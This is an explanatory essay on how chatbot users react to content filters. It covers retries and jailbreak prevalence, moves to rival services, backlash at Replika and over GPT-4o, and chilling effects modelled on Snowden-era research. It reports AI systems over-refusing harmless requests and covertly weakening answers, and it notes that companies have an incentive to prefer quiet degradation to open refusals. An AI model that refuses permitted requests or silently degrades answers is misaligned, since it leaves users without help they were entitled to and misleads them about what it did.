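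Changed wording is also common among people who aren't promoting anything harmful. On TikTok it is known as algospeak. Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators tried to predict how the platform's algorithm would process their videos and changed words they thought would lead to penalties. For example, they wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian". They wanted to avoid moderation they considered unjustified and still be found by their audience.

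The interviews show why people use algospeak, but they don't measure how common it is or whether it works. Some of it may be unnecessary, because a creator who stops using a word never learns whether TikTok was filtering it.

The comparison with chatbots is loose. Creators need a spelling that their audience will understand, so a successful one spreads in public, where researchers and moderators can see it. Chatbot users reword their requests in private, and they may also do so to give more information. The woman with flu, for example, might explain that she wants to know whether to skip her next tablet. This would help the service judge her request correctly, so it would be odd to call it evasion.

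### What AI users do after a refusal

AI users rarely have to choose whether to get around a filter, at least in the public records. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sampled conversations from two large public collections of chats. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and fewer than 1% in WildChat. Users' feedback was mostly about poor answers, not refusals.

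The clearest figures on retries come from people writing fiction. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) analysed 275,635 story requests in WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to have their chats published. The models refused about 23% of sexually explicit requests and 1.9% of the others.

After a refusal of a sensitive request, 17% of users' next prompts repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after an answer. People often repeat a request because they want another version of the story, so the refusal probably accounts for only about 9 of the 17 percentage points. Deshmukh and colleagues counted only exact repeats, so the share of users who tried again, including those who reworded the request, must be higher.

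The researchers also looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. They grouped each user's successive versions of a story request. In 83% of the groups that contained a jailbreak, the first version already had one. Most of these users seem to have arrived with a jailbreak ready, though some may have prepared it after the model refused a different request.

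Persistence alone is a poor sign of evasion, because users revised explicit stories more than other stories even when the model never refused. Among users who wrote both kinds, the groups of explicit requests without any refusals were 1.54 times as large as the groups of other requests. These users were apparently just very interested in the stories.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether a refusal makes users more or less likely to continue a conversation. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so simply comparing conversations with and without refusals would be misleading. Kireyev therefore used the randomness of language models, which sometimes refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. The difference in what users do next is then mostly due to the refusal. The result could still be wrong if refusals depended on some feature of the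 requests that Kireyev's measures missed.

Kireyev obtained 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model and one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect in either direction.

Kireyev deliberately included many risky requests in one set of conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. After a refusal, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained any text repeated the refused request or pushed it further. Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3% of these messages, compared with 4.6% of those sent after an answer. So at least 60% of the messages sent after a refusal retried or escalated the request without any recognised jailbreak tactic.

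These users seemed about 8 points more likely to continue after a refusal, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. It shrank to about 2 points when Kireyev compared only conversations from different users. Much of the apparent persistence came from repeat users.

Kireyev's method would also count a user who opens a new chat to try again as having left, because it checks for another message in the same conversation. Deshmukh and colleagues found that 94% of revised story prompts came in a different conversation from the version they revised. Some of the 3 to 17 points could therefore come from retries, while others come from users who gave up the question or took it to another service.

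None of this shows how often ordinary AI users try to get around filters. Both collections attract enthusiasts and people testing the models, and the models in these studies are now old. The studies are also about refusals that users could see. A retry after a quietly weakened answer would look like any other attempt to get a better answer.

### Are most retries harmless?

The logs contain what people wrote but not why they wrote it, so researchers can't sort retries cleanly into harmless ones and attempts at misuse. The earlier example of a million messages allows a rough calculation. There, a filter flagged 9,999 harmless messages and 99 harmful ones. Suppose that it blocks them all openly, that 17% of the harmless users try again, as the story writers did, and that every harmful user does. The harmless share of the retries is

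(0.17 × 9,999) ÷ (0.17 × 9,999 + 99) ≈ 94%.

So even if every harmful user persists and most harmless users give up, nearly all retries are harmless. A service that treated a second attempt as proof of bad intent would mostly punish people it had already blocked by mistake.

The result depends heavily on the filter's accuracy. With the lower error rate that Anthropic measured, the filter flagged about 500 harmless messages, of which 85 would lead to a retry, so harmless messages would account for 85 ÷ (85 + 99) ≈ 46% of retries. A retry is much better evidence of misuse when the filter makes few mistakes, though still far from proof. The 17% retry rate comes from sensitive story requests, and people with a medical question may well persist more often.

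### Where the comparison with state censorship breaks down

The Chinese findings come from a setting where ordinary people faced little risk for evading state censorship. When China blocked Instagram, it did not punish people for using a VPN to visit blocked sites. Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect to be weaker where governments do punish this. VPNs have also become harder to get in China since then, as Apple removed them from its Chinese app store in 2017.

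An AI user who rewords a harmless question usually risks losing their account, not going to jail. But the company can link every attempt to that account, so trying again could feel riskier to an honest user than using a VPN felt to a student in Beijing. Someone seeking help with a crime faces legal risks unrelated to the filter.

The Firewall and a chatbot's filter also leave users with different alternatives. China's government encouraged domestic services that could replace the blocked ones, which reduced the incentive to get past the Firewall, but those services were censored too. The woman with flu can still get her answer from the leaflet in the packet or from a pharmacist, and the chatbot's filter affects neither. Someone who wants to continue a conversation with a particular model may have no such alternative.

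Political censorship and AI filters differ most in what happens when people get around them. A student in Beijing who reads a blocked newspaper learns something, and the government loses some control. If someone gets past an AI filter on biological weapons, other people could die. A low rate of circumvention is therefore bad for citizens under political censorship but may be what the public needs from an AI filter.

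By Roberts's conditions, the people most likely to get past a filter are those who know about it, badly want what it blocks, and have time and skill. In China, these were often educated people interested in the wider world. When a company filters dangerous knowledge, they could include the few users it most needs to stop, while someone with a harmless question and little time gives up after the first block.

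## Do users move to other services?

A user who gets nowhere with one chatbot can open another in a new browser tab. The woman with flu might do that when the first answer leaves out the number she asked for. It is hard to say how often people switch, because most researchers have measured something slightly different. Some recorded which of two answers people preferred, and others asked people which services they used. Far fewer tracked what people did after a block. Preferences and complaints are weak evidence of switching, because someone can dislike every refusal and still keep their subscription.

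### Choosing between two answers

The largest body of evidence on preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two language models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. He distinguished "ethical" refusals, which cite safety, law or decency, from "technical" refusals, which cite something the model can't do, such as look up today's gold price. Disclaimers, where the model expresses a reservation but still attempts the task, were a separate category.

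| The model's response | Users chose it | Users chose the other answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When one model refused and the other answered normally, users chose the refusal 4% of the time if it was ethical and 13% of the time if it was technical. Pasch suggests that people accept a model's limits more readily than a judgment on their request. That may be right, but the two kinds of refusal also follow different kinds of prompts, which could explain part of the gap.

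The penalty also varied with what people had asked for. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags risky text. The tool flagged 30% of them, and many of the rest were requests for mild jokes or help with cheating in video games. Users chose the refusal 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. The rate was 15% for prompts about illegal activity and 5% for violent or sexual ones.

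Users therefore seem a little more forgiving when a refusal has an obvious reason. But the comparison between flagged and unflagged prompts doesn't account for what the other model did. A clearly dangerous prompt probably makes both models more likely to refuse, and if both refuse, the user has no better answer to choose.

These penalties are large, but they apply to few answers. Ethical refusals made up about 2.7% of the responses. After adjusting for the models and other features of the answers, Pasch estimates that such a refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points. The effect on a model's overall win rate is

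2.7% × 37 ≈ 1 percentage point.

A company looking at its average score would barely notice this, but a user whose work keeps triggering the filter could find the product useless. It is also unusually easy to reject a refusal in the Arena, because the alternative is already on the screen. The Arena's visitors choose to spend time comparing models, so they may care more about refusals than most people.

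### Strict models leave room for permissive ones

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used comparisons from the same website, under its later name LMArena, to study how such preferences could affect the market. They estimated a discrete choice model, a statistical model of how people pick one option from several, in which each option has a score for its appeal and people are more likely to choose options with higher scores. Their model covers whether users send a risky prompt and which language model they judge to give the best response when some may refuse.

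Kireyev and Vitorino compared proprietary models, which companies keep to themselves, with open ones, which anyone can download and run. The proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more often, so open models of lower quality could compete for risky prompts. The researchers conclude that forcing every model to follow the same moderation rules could increase market concentration, because the open models would lose this advantage.

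An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is one proprietary model, whose answers have a score of 2, and one open model, whose answers have a score of 1. A refusal by either has a score of −1. In the simplest discrete choice model, an option's share is *e* (about 2.718) raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all options. For safe prompts, the proprietary model's share is

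e² ÷ (e² + e¹) ≈ 73%.

If the proprietary model refuses risky prompts and the open one answers them, its share of those prompts is

e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e¹) ≈ 12%.

If a tenth of all prompts are risky, the proprietary model's overall share is 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 12% ≈ 67%. If a law made both models refuse risky prompts, users would have no reason to prefer either model for them, so each would get half, and the proprietary share would rise to about 71%. If both models instead answered everything, it would rise to 73%. In this example, a uniform rule helps the market leader whether it is strict or lax.

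The example holds the number of risky prompts fixed, whereas Kireyev and Vitorino also model whether users send them. They derive market shares from preferences on a test site, where people have no subscription to cancel or chat history to lose, so people in the real market would probably switch services less readily.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, provides some evidence on real usage. It uses data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate where demand goes when a price rises on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. A 1% price increase for one product raised the use of other products in the same group (open or proprietary) by about 0.126% on average, but raised the use of products in the other group by only about 0.008%.

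Developers who leave a proprietary model over its price mostly seem to choose another proprietary model. This is a reason to doubt that many of them would move to open models because of strict moderation. But a refusal could affect them differently from a price increase, because if every proprietary model refuses the same request, an open model may be the only alternative.

### What users say about the services they use

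Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 AI chatbot users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks*. Of the 170 who gave complete data on how many services they had used in the past six months, 82.4% had used at least two and 52.9% at least three. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible because a user can open another tab.

Participants also described the limitation of AI chatbots that frustrated them most. Of 170 answers, 26 (15.3%) were about censorship, such as refusals of harmless requests or blocks on creative writing. Only made-up facts drew more complaints (38). The censorship complaints were mostly about ChatGPT and Claude.

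Among 26 Grok users, content policy was the most important reason for choosing the service, with an average rating of 3.69 out of 5. Users of every other service gave it a lower average rating, but with so few Grok users, the margin of error is about half a point either way. Only six Grok users said they had switched from another main service, five of them from ChatGPT. Grok's users were no happier overall than ChatGPT's, with average satisfaction of 3.50 against 3.78.

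The researchers recruited respondents mainly through technology communities on Reddit and professional networks. Almost 80% of the main sample used AI daily, and developers were the largest occupational group. Such people are more likely than most to try several services and to run into filters. The researchers also sorted the free-text answers themselves, without an independent check, and advise treating the counts as rough.

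Zou (2026), who works for a company called Profound, ran a larger survey, reported in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. It covered 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026, with results weighted to represent such users nationally. Four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, about the same share as in the smaller survey. But only about 43% multi-homed in the stricter sense of relying on different assistants for different kinds of task, such as one for coding and another for personal advice.

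In Zou's survey, about 20% of users had tried Grok in the past month, but only 1.8% relied on it as their main assistant. If Grok's content policy attracts people, most of them apparently use it for particular purposes and rely mainly on another assistant.

People who use two assistants can easily take a single question from one to the other without leaving either service. If the woman with flu gets her number from Gemini and returns to ChatGPT the next day, she is still OpenAI's customer, so its subscription figures wouldn't show that she had used Gemini. Neither of the two surveys reports how many people took a question elsewhere, or changed services, because of a block.

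Moving to another service also helps only if that service filters differently. The tests of Chinese chatbots suggest that it often might, since Baidu-Chat blocked far more of the sensitive questions than Doubao did. But an answer from Doubao could still leave out what the user wanted to know.

### What users do after a refusal

Chat logs usually record behaviour within only one service. Kireyev's estimates, for instance, can't show whether a user who stopped writing after a refusal opened a rival chatbot.

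As evidence on longer absences, Kireyev cites a 2020 study by Li and colleagues of a banking chatbot. Of the customers who abandoned the chatbot for good, about 45% had met only one error that stopped them making progress, and 90% had met three or fewer. These figures leave out the customers who met an error and came back, so they don't show how often a single error drives customers away.

### What happened at Replika

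Replika is an app that gives users an AI friend or partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's developer responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, without warning for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

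For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 afterwards, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The balance did not shift like this in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update later in 2023, so the removal very probably caused it.

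De Freitas and colleagues counted posts, which don't show how many users left. An angry user who posts every day may still be paying, and someone who deleted the app may never have posted. Posts rose from 3,072 in the 33 days before the change to 9,721 in the 26 days from February 3, or from about 93 to 374 a day. Anyone who used forum activity to measure Replika's popularity would conclude that the app was booming.

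On March 24, Replika let users who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version of their companion, including the erotic role-play. The reversal suggests the company took users' anger seriously. It may have been losing subscribers, but it could also have worried about its reputation or about those in distress.

Many Replika users probably stayed. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 users, who reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to a close human friend. Replika also sold lifetime subscriptions for about $300, and buyers would save nothing by leaving.

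### Companions that users can't take with them

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that its developer shut down. Many experienced the closure as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another service. So people may try to move even a close relationship with an AI when they have to, but the study doesn't show how many would have done so because of a filter.

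Users may also doubt that the recreated companion is the same one. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), which is about China's changes to its AI rules, describes work by Lee and colleagues in which participants questioned whether transfers preserved a companion's identity. The claim that users lose almost nothing by switching holds much better for someone who needs a fact and can open a new tab than for someone who wants the companion they know.

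Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI companion that people were using. They found immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts in the services' Reddit communities. This is serious evidence of distress, but the researchers, like those in the Replika study, didn't count how many users left. Unless users lost their companion completely, the researchers included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, so their sample can't show how often users accept a change without protest.

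One case is Character.AI, which announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by late November. Any fall in the number of young users after that would mostly reflect this ban. Users have separately complained about the service's content filter, but the forum posts that record these complaints don't show who stopped using the service.

### The GPT-4o protests

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users who thought of the older model as a friend or companion protested at once. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues later extended their Replika research to the GPT-5 launch, using 54,861 online posts and seven surveys with a total of 1,452 participants. Their evidence on both events is again what people wrote and said.

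OpenAI later made GPT-4o selectable again, but its safety router could still pass a message to another model. Users got angry again when the company held a question session on Reddit about GPT-5.1. The Decoder reports more than 1,200 comments and over 1,300 downvotes within hours. Users who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 complained of answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". They said complaining about work or describing a fight in Dungeons & Dragons could trigger the switch. Some asked OpenAI to let paying customers turn the router off.

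These users were asking for a better ChatGPT, which suggests that many hoped to stay. No rival could offer GPT-4o, so leaving would have meant losing the model they were trying to keep. The Decoder also cautions that the forum attracts unusually engaged users, while most ChatGPT users never look at the choice of models.

Neither the report on the question session nor the research on the GPT-5 launch measures how many people left ChatGPT. Some protesters may have cancelled, but counting comments can't show how many. A proper measurement would track cancellations and reduced use in the same accounts over several months, and compare those accounts with ones the router rarely affected. A fall in ChatGPT's total use that autumn would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI had replaced its main model only weeks before users noticed the router.

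### If the people a filter blocks leave, is anyone safer?

A company can easily overestimate how much harm its filter prevents if some of the people it blocks go elsewhere. Suppose that 100 people a month each get dangerous help from a service once. The company adds a filter that stops 95 of them, and its records show a 95% fall. But 60 of the 95 move to a service without a filter and get the same help there. The monthly total is now

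5 + 60 = 65,

so the harm has fallen by 35%. The company sees only the 5.

More generally, the remaining harm is r + m × q, where r is the number of harmful answers the first service still gives, m is the number of people who move, and q is the average number of harmful answers each of them gets from the new service. If the new service has a weaker model that gives a harmful answer to only half of them, the total is 5 + 60 × 0.5 = 35, and the filter has prevented 65% of the harm. If each person who moves gets two harmful answers a month, the total is 5 + 60 × 2 = 125, which is more than before the filter existed.

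The benefit of a company's filter thus depends partly on its competitors. It is greatest when blocked users have no comparable alternative, as when only one company's model is capable enough to give the dangerous help. It shrinks when they can download a similar model without the filter for free. Kireyev and Vitorino's result therefore poses a problem for regulators. Permissive models keep the market more competitive by answering requests that stricter models refuse. Uniform rules would stop them from answering those requests but might leave the market with fewer strong competitors.

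Kireyev found that a refusal from GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a general sample of conversations, but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen to include many risky ones. Kireyev takes the difference as a sign that the effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. Casual users may give up while more determined users keep trying. If the same is true of leaving a service, a filter could drive away harmless customers and keep many of the people it was meant to stop.

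When users whom a filter wrongly blocks leave a service, they stop complaining about the filter, so a company that judges it by the number of complaints could conclude that it has improved even if it hasn't. Awan and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it, and they suggest that some dissatisfied users had already left.

### Leaving because of a filter nobody noticed

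All this evidence on refusals is about blocks that users could see. Arena visitors read the refusals before rejecting them, and Replika's users knew at once that their companions had changed. Users have no reason to leave over a filter they don't notice.

A hidden filter might lead users to switch services even if they don't know it exists. Someone who gives the same task to two assistants could find that the filtered one does it worse, conclude that its model is less capable, and move the work to the other. The company might not learn that the filter was the cause, because the customer would complain about quality, if at all.

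A company probably loses fewer customers when its model softens answers than when it refuses. In the Arena, an answer with an ethical disclaimer won 27% of the time against a normal answer, compared with 4% for an ethical refusal. A disclaimer openly states a reservation, so it differs from partial compliance or covert degradation, but the gap suggests that users are much more tolerant when they get some kind of answer. A company that wants to restrict its model without losing customers therefore has a reason to prefer weaker answers to open refusals.

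That advantage lasts only while the filter stays secret. Once some researchers learned about the Fable safeguard, for example, they were less willing to use the model.

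## Do users stop asking?

A user can keep using a service but stop asking it certain questions. The woman with flu might have read on a forum that questions about overdoses get accounts flagged. If she then doesn't ask hers, the company's records will show no block, complaint or cancellation.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up a lawful activity because they fear the consequences or can't tell what they would be. This excludes a poisoner who decides not to ask, because the rule is meant to deter that person. It also excludes people who never wanted the information and people who asked and were blocked.

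Chilling effects are hard to measure because nobody records the questions people would otherwise have asked. According to Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote the classic account of chilling effects in 1978, thought the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

### Why people keep quiet

Schauer's explanation was fear of punishment, made worse by doubt that the legal system would protect an innocent person. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, put more weight on the fear of being watched. People who don't expect to be prosecuted may still worry that the authorities will label them as deviant, or that a record of what they read will leak. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, drew on social psychology to argue that surveillance also pushes people to conform. Uncertainty about the rule adds to these fears,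 because people who don't know where the limit is can't be sure they haven't crossed it.

A hidden AI filter can produce most of this. The punishments are mild compared with prison, but a user can lose access to a model or pay for a blocked request. A filter can also make people feel watched, because it checks what they write. Conformity seems less important because a private chat has no audience, although a partner or employer may be able to see chats on a shared or work account. A hidden filter most easily produces uncertainty, because the company is withholding the rule.

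### What happened to Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

The best-known measurements come from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). One programme, PRISM, collected data from companies including Google and Microsoft.

Penney tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious. The Department of Homeland Security had a list of keywords for monitoring social media, and 48 English Wikipedia articles matched its terrorism section, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. For each month, the statistical model was

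views = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + d × (months since the disclosures).

Here c measures a sudden drop and d a change in the long-term trend. The model found these drops in June 2013:

| Group of articles | Drop, as a share of May's views | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 34% | Yes |
| The same group without "Hamas" | 24% | Yes |
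| The 30 that raised the most privacy concerns | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views that month, so Penney treats only the remaining 10 points or so of the drop as evidence of a chilling effect. Views of domestic security articles fell 19%, only 7 points less than views of the most sensitive terrorism articles. The 19% drop wasn't statistically significant but could still be real, so the comparison is less clear than it looks. But when Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's views to resemble the previous month's, the gap widened to 18 points (25% for the terrorism articles against 7% for the domestic security articles).

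The choice of topics is also open to criticism. Penney asked 415 people recruited online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is below the midpoint. Restricting the analysis to the 30 most sensitive articles answers part of this objection. But if fear caused the drop, we would expect these articles to have lost clearly more readers than the full group, and they lost only slightly more (26% compared with 24%).

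Part of the drop in reading about terrorism could also have been a return to normal, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in the subject just before the disclosures.

The evidence is weakest on how long the effect lasted. With all 48 articles included, the long-term trend didn't change significantly. Without the "Hamas" article, it turned from a gain of about 41,000 views a month into a loss of about 26,000. Wars in Gaza had caused enormous spikes in that article's views, which was a good reason to exclude it, but the finding of a lasting chill depends on that exclusion.

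The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the study's careful method but pointed out that it counted only desktop views, while readers were moving to phones. One of Penney's replies was that views of Wikipedia as a whole kept rising, but that total covered all platforms, so it can't be fairly compared with desktop views. The domestic security articles make a fairer comparison if, as seems likely, their counts were also desktop only. Their trend didn't change significantly after June 2013, so the move to phones probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

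### What happened to Google searches

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) studied 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries throughout 2013. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, Google's most popular searches and a list of personally embarrassing subjects. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get the searcher into trouble with the government, friends or others.

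After the disclosures, searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user in trouble with the government fell by about 2 points relative to other terms, on an index where the average was 13. The fall was 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 elsewhere. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell only outside the United States.

The effect was small, but its exact size is uncertain. Marthews and Tucker describe it as roughly 10%, while Penney, citing the same working paper, gives 5%. Google publishes only a relative index, so nobody outside the company can convert the fall into a number of searches. When newspapers reported an earlier version of the study, *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

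To check their result, Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis with a date in June 2012, when nothing had happened, and found no effect, so the usual summer lull isn't the explanation. The fall in the United States was about as large when they used only the five weeks on either side of the disclosures.

Their check on news coverage is less convincing. They added the number of stories mentioning the NSA and Snowden in each country and week to their model, and the results didn't change. But the model already allowed for differences between weeks, so for the United States alone the news count was redundant and dropped out. The check also used the same count for every search term, so it can't rule out that the Snowden story drew attention away from particular subjects.

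Some people may have taken their sensitive searches to another search engine. DuckDuckGo, which promises more privacy, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013, but sensitive searches are a tiny share of all searches, so even a small migration could explain part of the fall.

Another study suggests that the effect was brief. Penney reports that Sören Preibusch looked at Bing searches and at use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, and found that people's behaviour changed at once but the changes "faded quickly".

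In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) reply to sceptics that the research lets lawmakers move on from whether surveillance chills people to what to do about it. That seems fair for the weeks after the disclosures, since two studies with different data and methods found a fall, but it is premature to treat a lasting effect as settled.

### How many people say they held back?

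A press report republished by Strategic Study India (2016) describes a survey in which 87% of American adults had heard of the disclosures. Of those, 13% said they had avoided using certain terms online. As a share of all adults, that is

0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 11%.

In a 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, 28% of the members who responded said they had cut back on or avoided some activities because they feared surveillance.

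Such survey answers may overstate the effect, because people tend to express more concern about privacy than they show in their behaviour. Penney describes an experiment that fits this pattern, in which Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people more cautious. However, the participants had a say in whether they were exposed, so the most cautious could protect themselves in advance.

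### Do vague rules silence more people than clear ones?

Scholars of China have argued that a government can silence more people by keeping its rules vague. In a 2002 essay, Perry Link compared Chinese censorship to a giant anaconda coiled in a chandelier. The snake hardly ever moves, and the people underneath decide for themselves what to avoid. Link thought a vague accusation frightens more people than a precise one and makes each of them give up more.

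Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid developed the idea in *Amplifying Silence* (2012). They asked why most Chinese lawyers and journalists stay within political limits when the state punishes far fewer than 1% of them, and argued that uncertainty magnifies the effect of a few crackdowns. Professionals tell one another "control parables", stories about a colleague who went too far and what happened next, and listeners infer where the limit is. A forum post about a banned AI account could work the same way, even if the writer is wrong about the reason for the ban.

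A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that people ask a question when its value to them is greater than the expected penalty:

value of the answer > perceived chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty.

Suppose the woman with flu values a quick answer at $1 and keeping her account and its history at $200. She asks only if she thinks the chance of losing the account is below 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5%. If the company states clearly that questions about safe doses never count against anyone, she estimates a chance close to zero and asks. Without such a statement, she might guess 1% and not ask, even if the true chance is one in a million.

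But vagueness can also embolden people. Someone with a forbidden question will probably give up if they know the penalty is certain, but may ask anyway if they think the chance of a penalty is 50%. So a vague rule can deter more lawful questions and fewer harmful ones than a clear rule with the same penalty.

There is also a lot of evidence that people carry on despite censorship. In the Chinese surveys Roberts described, very few people said fear stopped them from getting past the Great Firewall, and social media users whose posts were removed became more likely to keep writing about the subject. These findings don't necessarily contradict Stern and Hassid, who studied lawyers and journalists. Those professionals work under their own names and can lose their careers, while ordinary social media users usually have less at stake.

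Urgent interest can also outweigh fear. In July 2014, a year after the Snowden disclosures, the Wikipedia article on Hamas had 1.2 million views, about 17 times its average outside the two months of war. Penney suggests that people may have wanted to understand the conflict more than they worried about surveillance, or that the war brought in new readers who were less worried to begin with.

None of this research compared a vague rule with a clear one while keeping the penalty the same. Vague rules plausibly deter more lawful speech than clear ones, but the size of this effect is unknown. It probably matters most to people with a lot to lose.

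### Asking chatbots about reproductive health

In the United States, some people who ask chatbots about abortion have a lot to lose. The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and some states have since banned it. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people aged 22 to 45 who had asked a chatbot about sexual or reproductive health. All were assigned female at birth, and four described themselves as non-binary. Half lived in states that ban abortion and half in states where it is legal.

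Most participants (fifteen) were comfortable with or neutral about asking chatbots about their reproductive health, often because they considered the subject normal. But in the states with abortion bans, six said they would avoid asking a chatbot about abortion, mainly because of the legal risk, and only two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five had asked or would ask and four wouldn't.

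Some of the four preferred more reliable sources, so their avoidance was a choice between services rather than a chilling effect. Another lived in Virginia, where abortion is legal, and didn't feel at risk, but disliked the idea that a court could one day demand the data. This person had once used a separate account, a private browser window and a VPN to ask about period cramps.

Participants also had theories about hidden filters. One wondered whether ChatGPT "is not allowed to say certain things in different states", such as how to induce an abortion. Others expected chatbots to deflect the question, even where abortion is legal, by telling the user to see a healthcare provider. Nine worried about government surveillance of sensitive conversations, and some imagined that certain words, combined with a user's location, would get the user flagged. The interviews don't show that any chatbot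 works this way.

The clearest case of a user not asking came from a woman in Tennessee, who told the researchers, "I wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't". She gave privacy as her reason. Another participant feared that someone who had searched for abortion and later miscarried could come under suspicion, even though miscarriage is not a crime.

Withholding details was much more common than giving up a question. Fifteen of the 18 left out information such as their name, age or symptoms. One said she got only general information back because she gave only general information. To an observer, this looks the same as partial compliance. The woman with flu could get a vague answer about her tablets because of a filter, or because she was too nervous to mention how many she had taken.

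Kaleva and colleagues chose the participants for variety, so their numbers can't show how common any of this is. They also interviewed only people who already used chatbots for these subjects, which left out anyone too worried to start. Most of the fear was about police and courts, and a company can't remove that fear by publishing its filter's rules. The study is good evidence that people hold back from asking chatbots lawful questions, but weaker evidence that filters are the reason.

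The AI safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable after learning of its hidden safeguard are a more direct example. They were afraid of getting worse answers without knowing it, although they had no reason to fear the police.

### The filter nobody suspects

A filter can't deter users from asking if they don't suspect it exists. According to NSA slides, PRISM began collecting data from Google in January 2009, and for more than four years hardly any users could have changed their searches because of it. Marthews and Tucker say they measured the effect of publicity about surveillance, not of the surveillance itself.

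A rumoured filter, on the other hand, can silence people it would never have affected. Suppose that a million people have a harmless question on a sensitive subject, and that a filter would wrongly block 1 in 1,000 of them. If nobody suspects the filter, they all ask, and it blocks 1,000. Now suppose that a rumour reaches 20% of them and 5% of those keep quiet. The number who fall silent is

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 10,000.

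The filter would have blocked only about 10 of these people. The other 9,990 gave up a question that it would have let through. But the company's records show a slight improvement, because the number of wrongly blocked requests falls from 1,000 to 990.

This calculation doesn't include the filter's error rate. A company could make the filter ten times more accurate, or switch it off, and the 10,000 would stay silent until they heard about the change and believed it.

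Users who don't suspect a filter may still lose interest after a run of poor answers. This is disappointment rather than a chilling effect, because they aren't afraid of anything. The company might bring back frightened users by reassuring them, but it would need to give disappointed users better answers.

### Telling silence from satisfaction

A user who stops asking about a sensitive subject may be afraid, may have got what they needed, or may have taken the question to a rival company. The company can't tell which from that alone. Data on the user's other questions, and on what they do elsewhere, would help tell these explanations apart.

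| What happened | Sensitive questions on this service | Other questions on this service | The same question elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user was satisfied | Stop after a useful answer | Continue | No |
| The user moved only the sensitive question | Stop | Continue | Yes |
| The user left the service | Stop | Stop | Probably |
| The user fell silent | Stop, or never start, without a useful answer | Continue | No |

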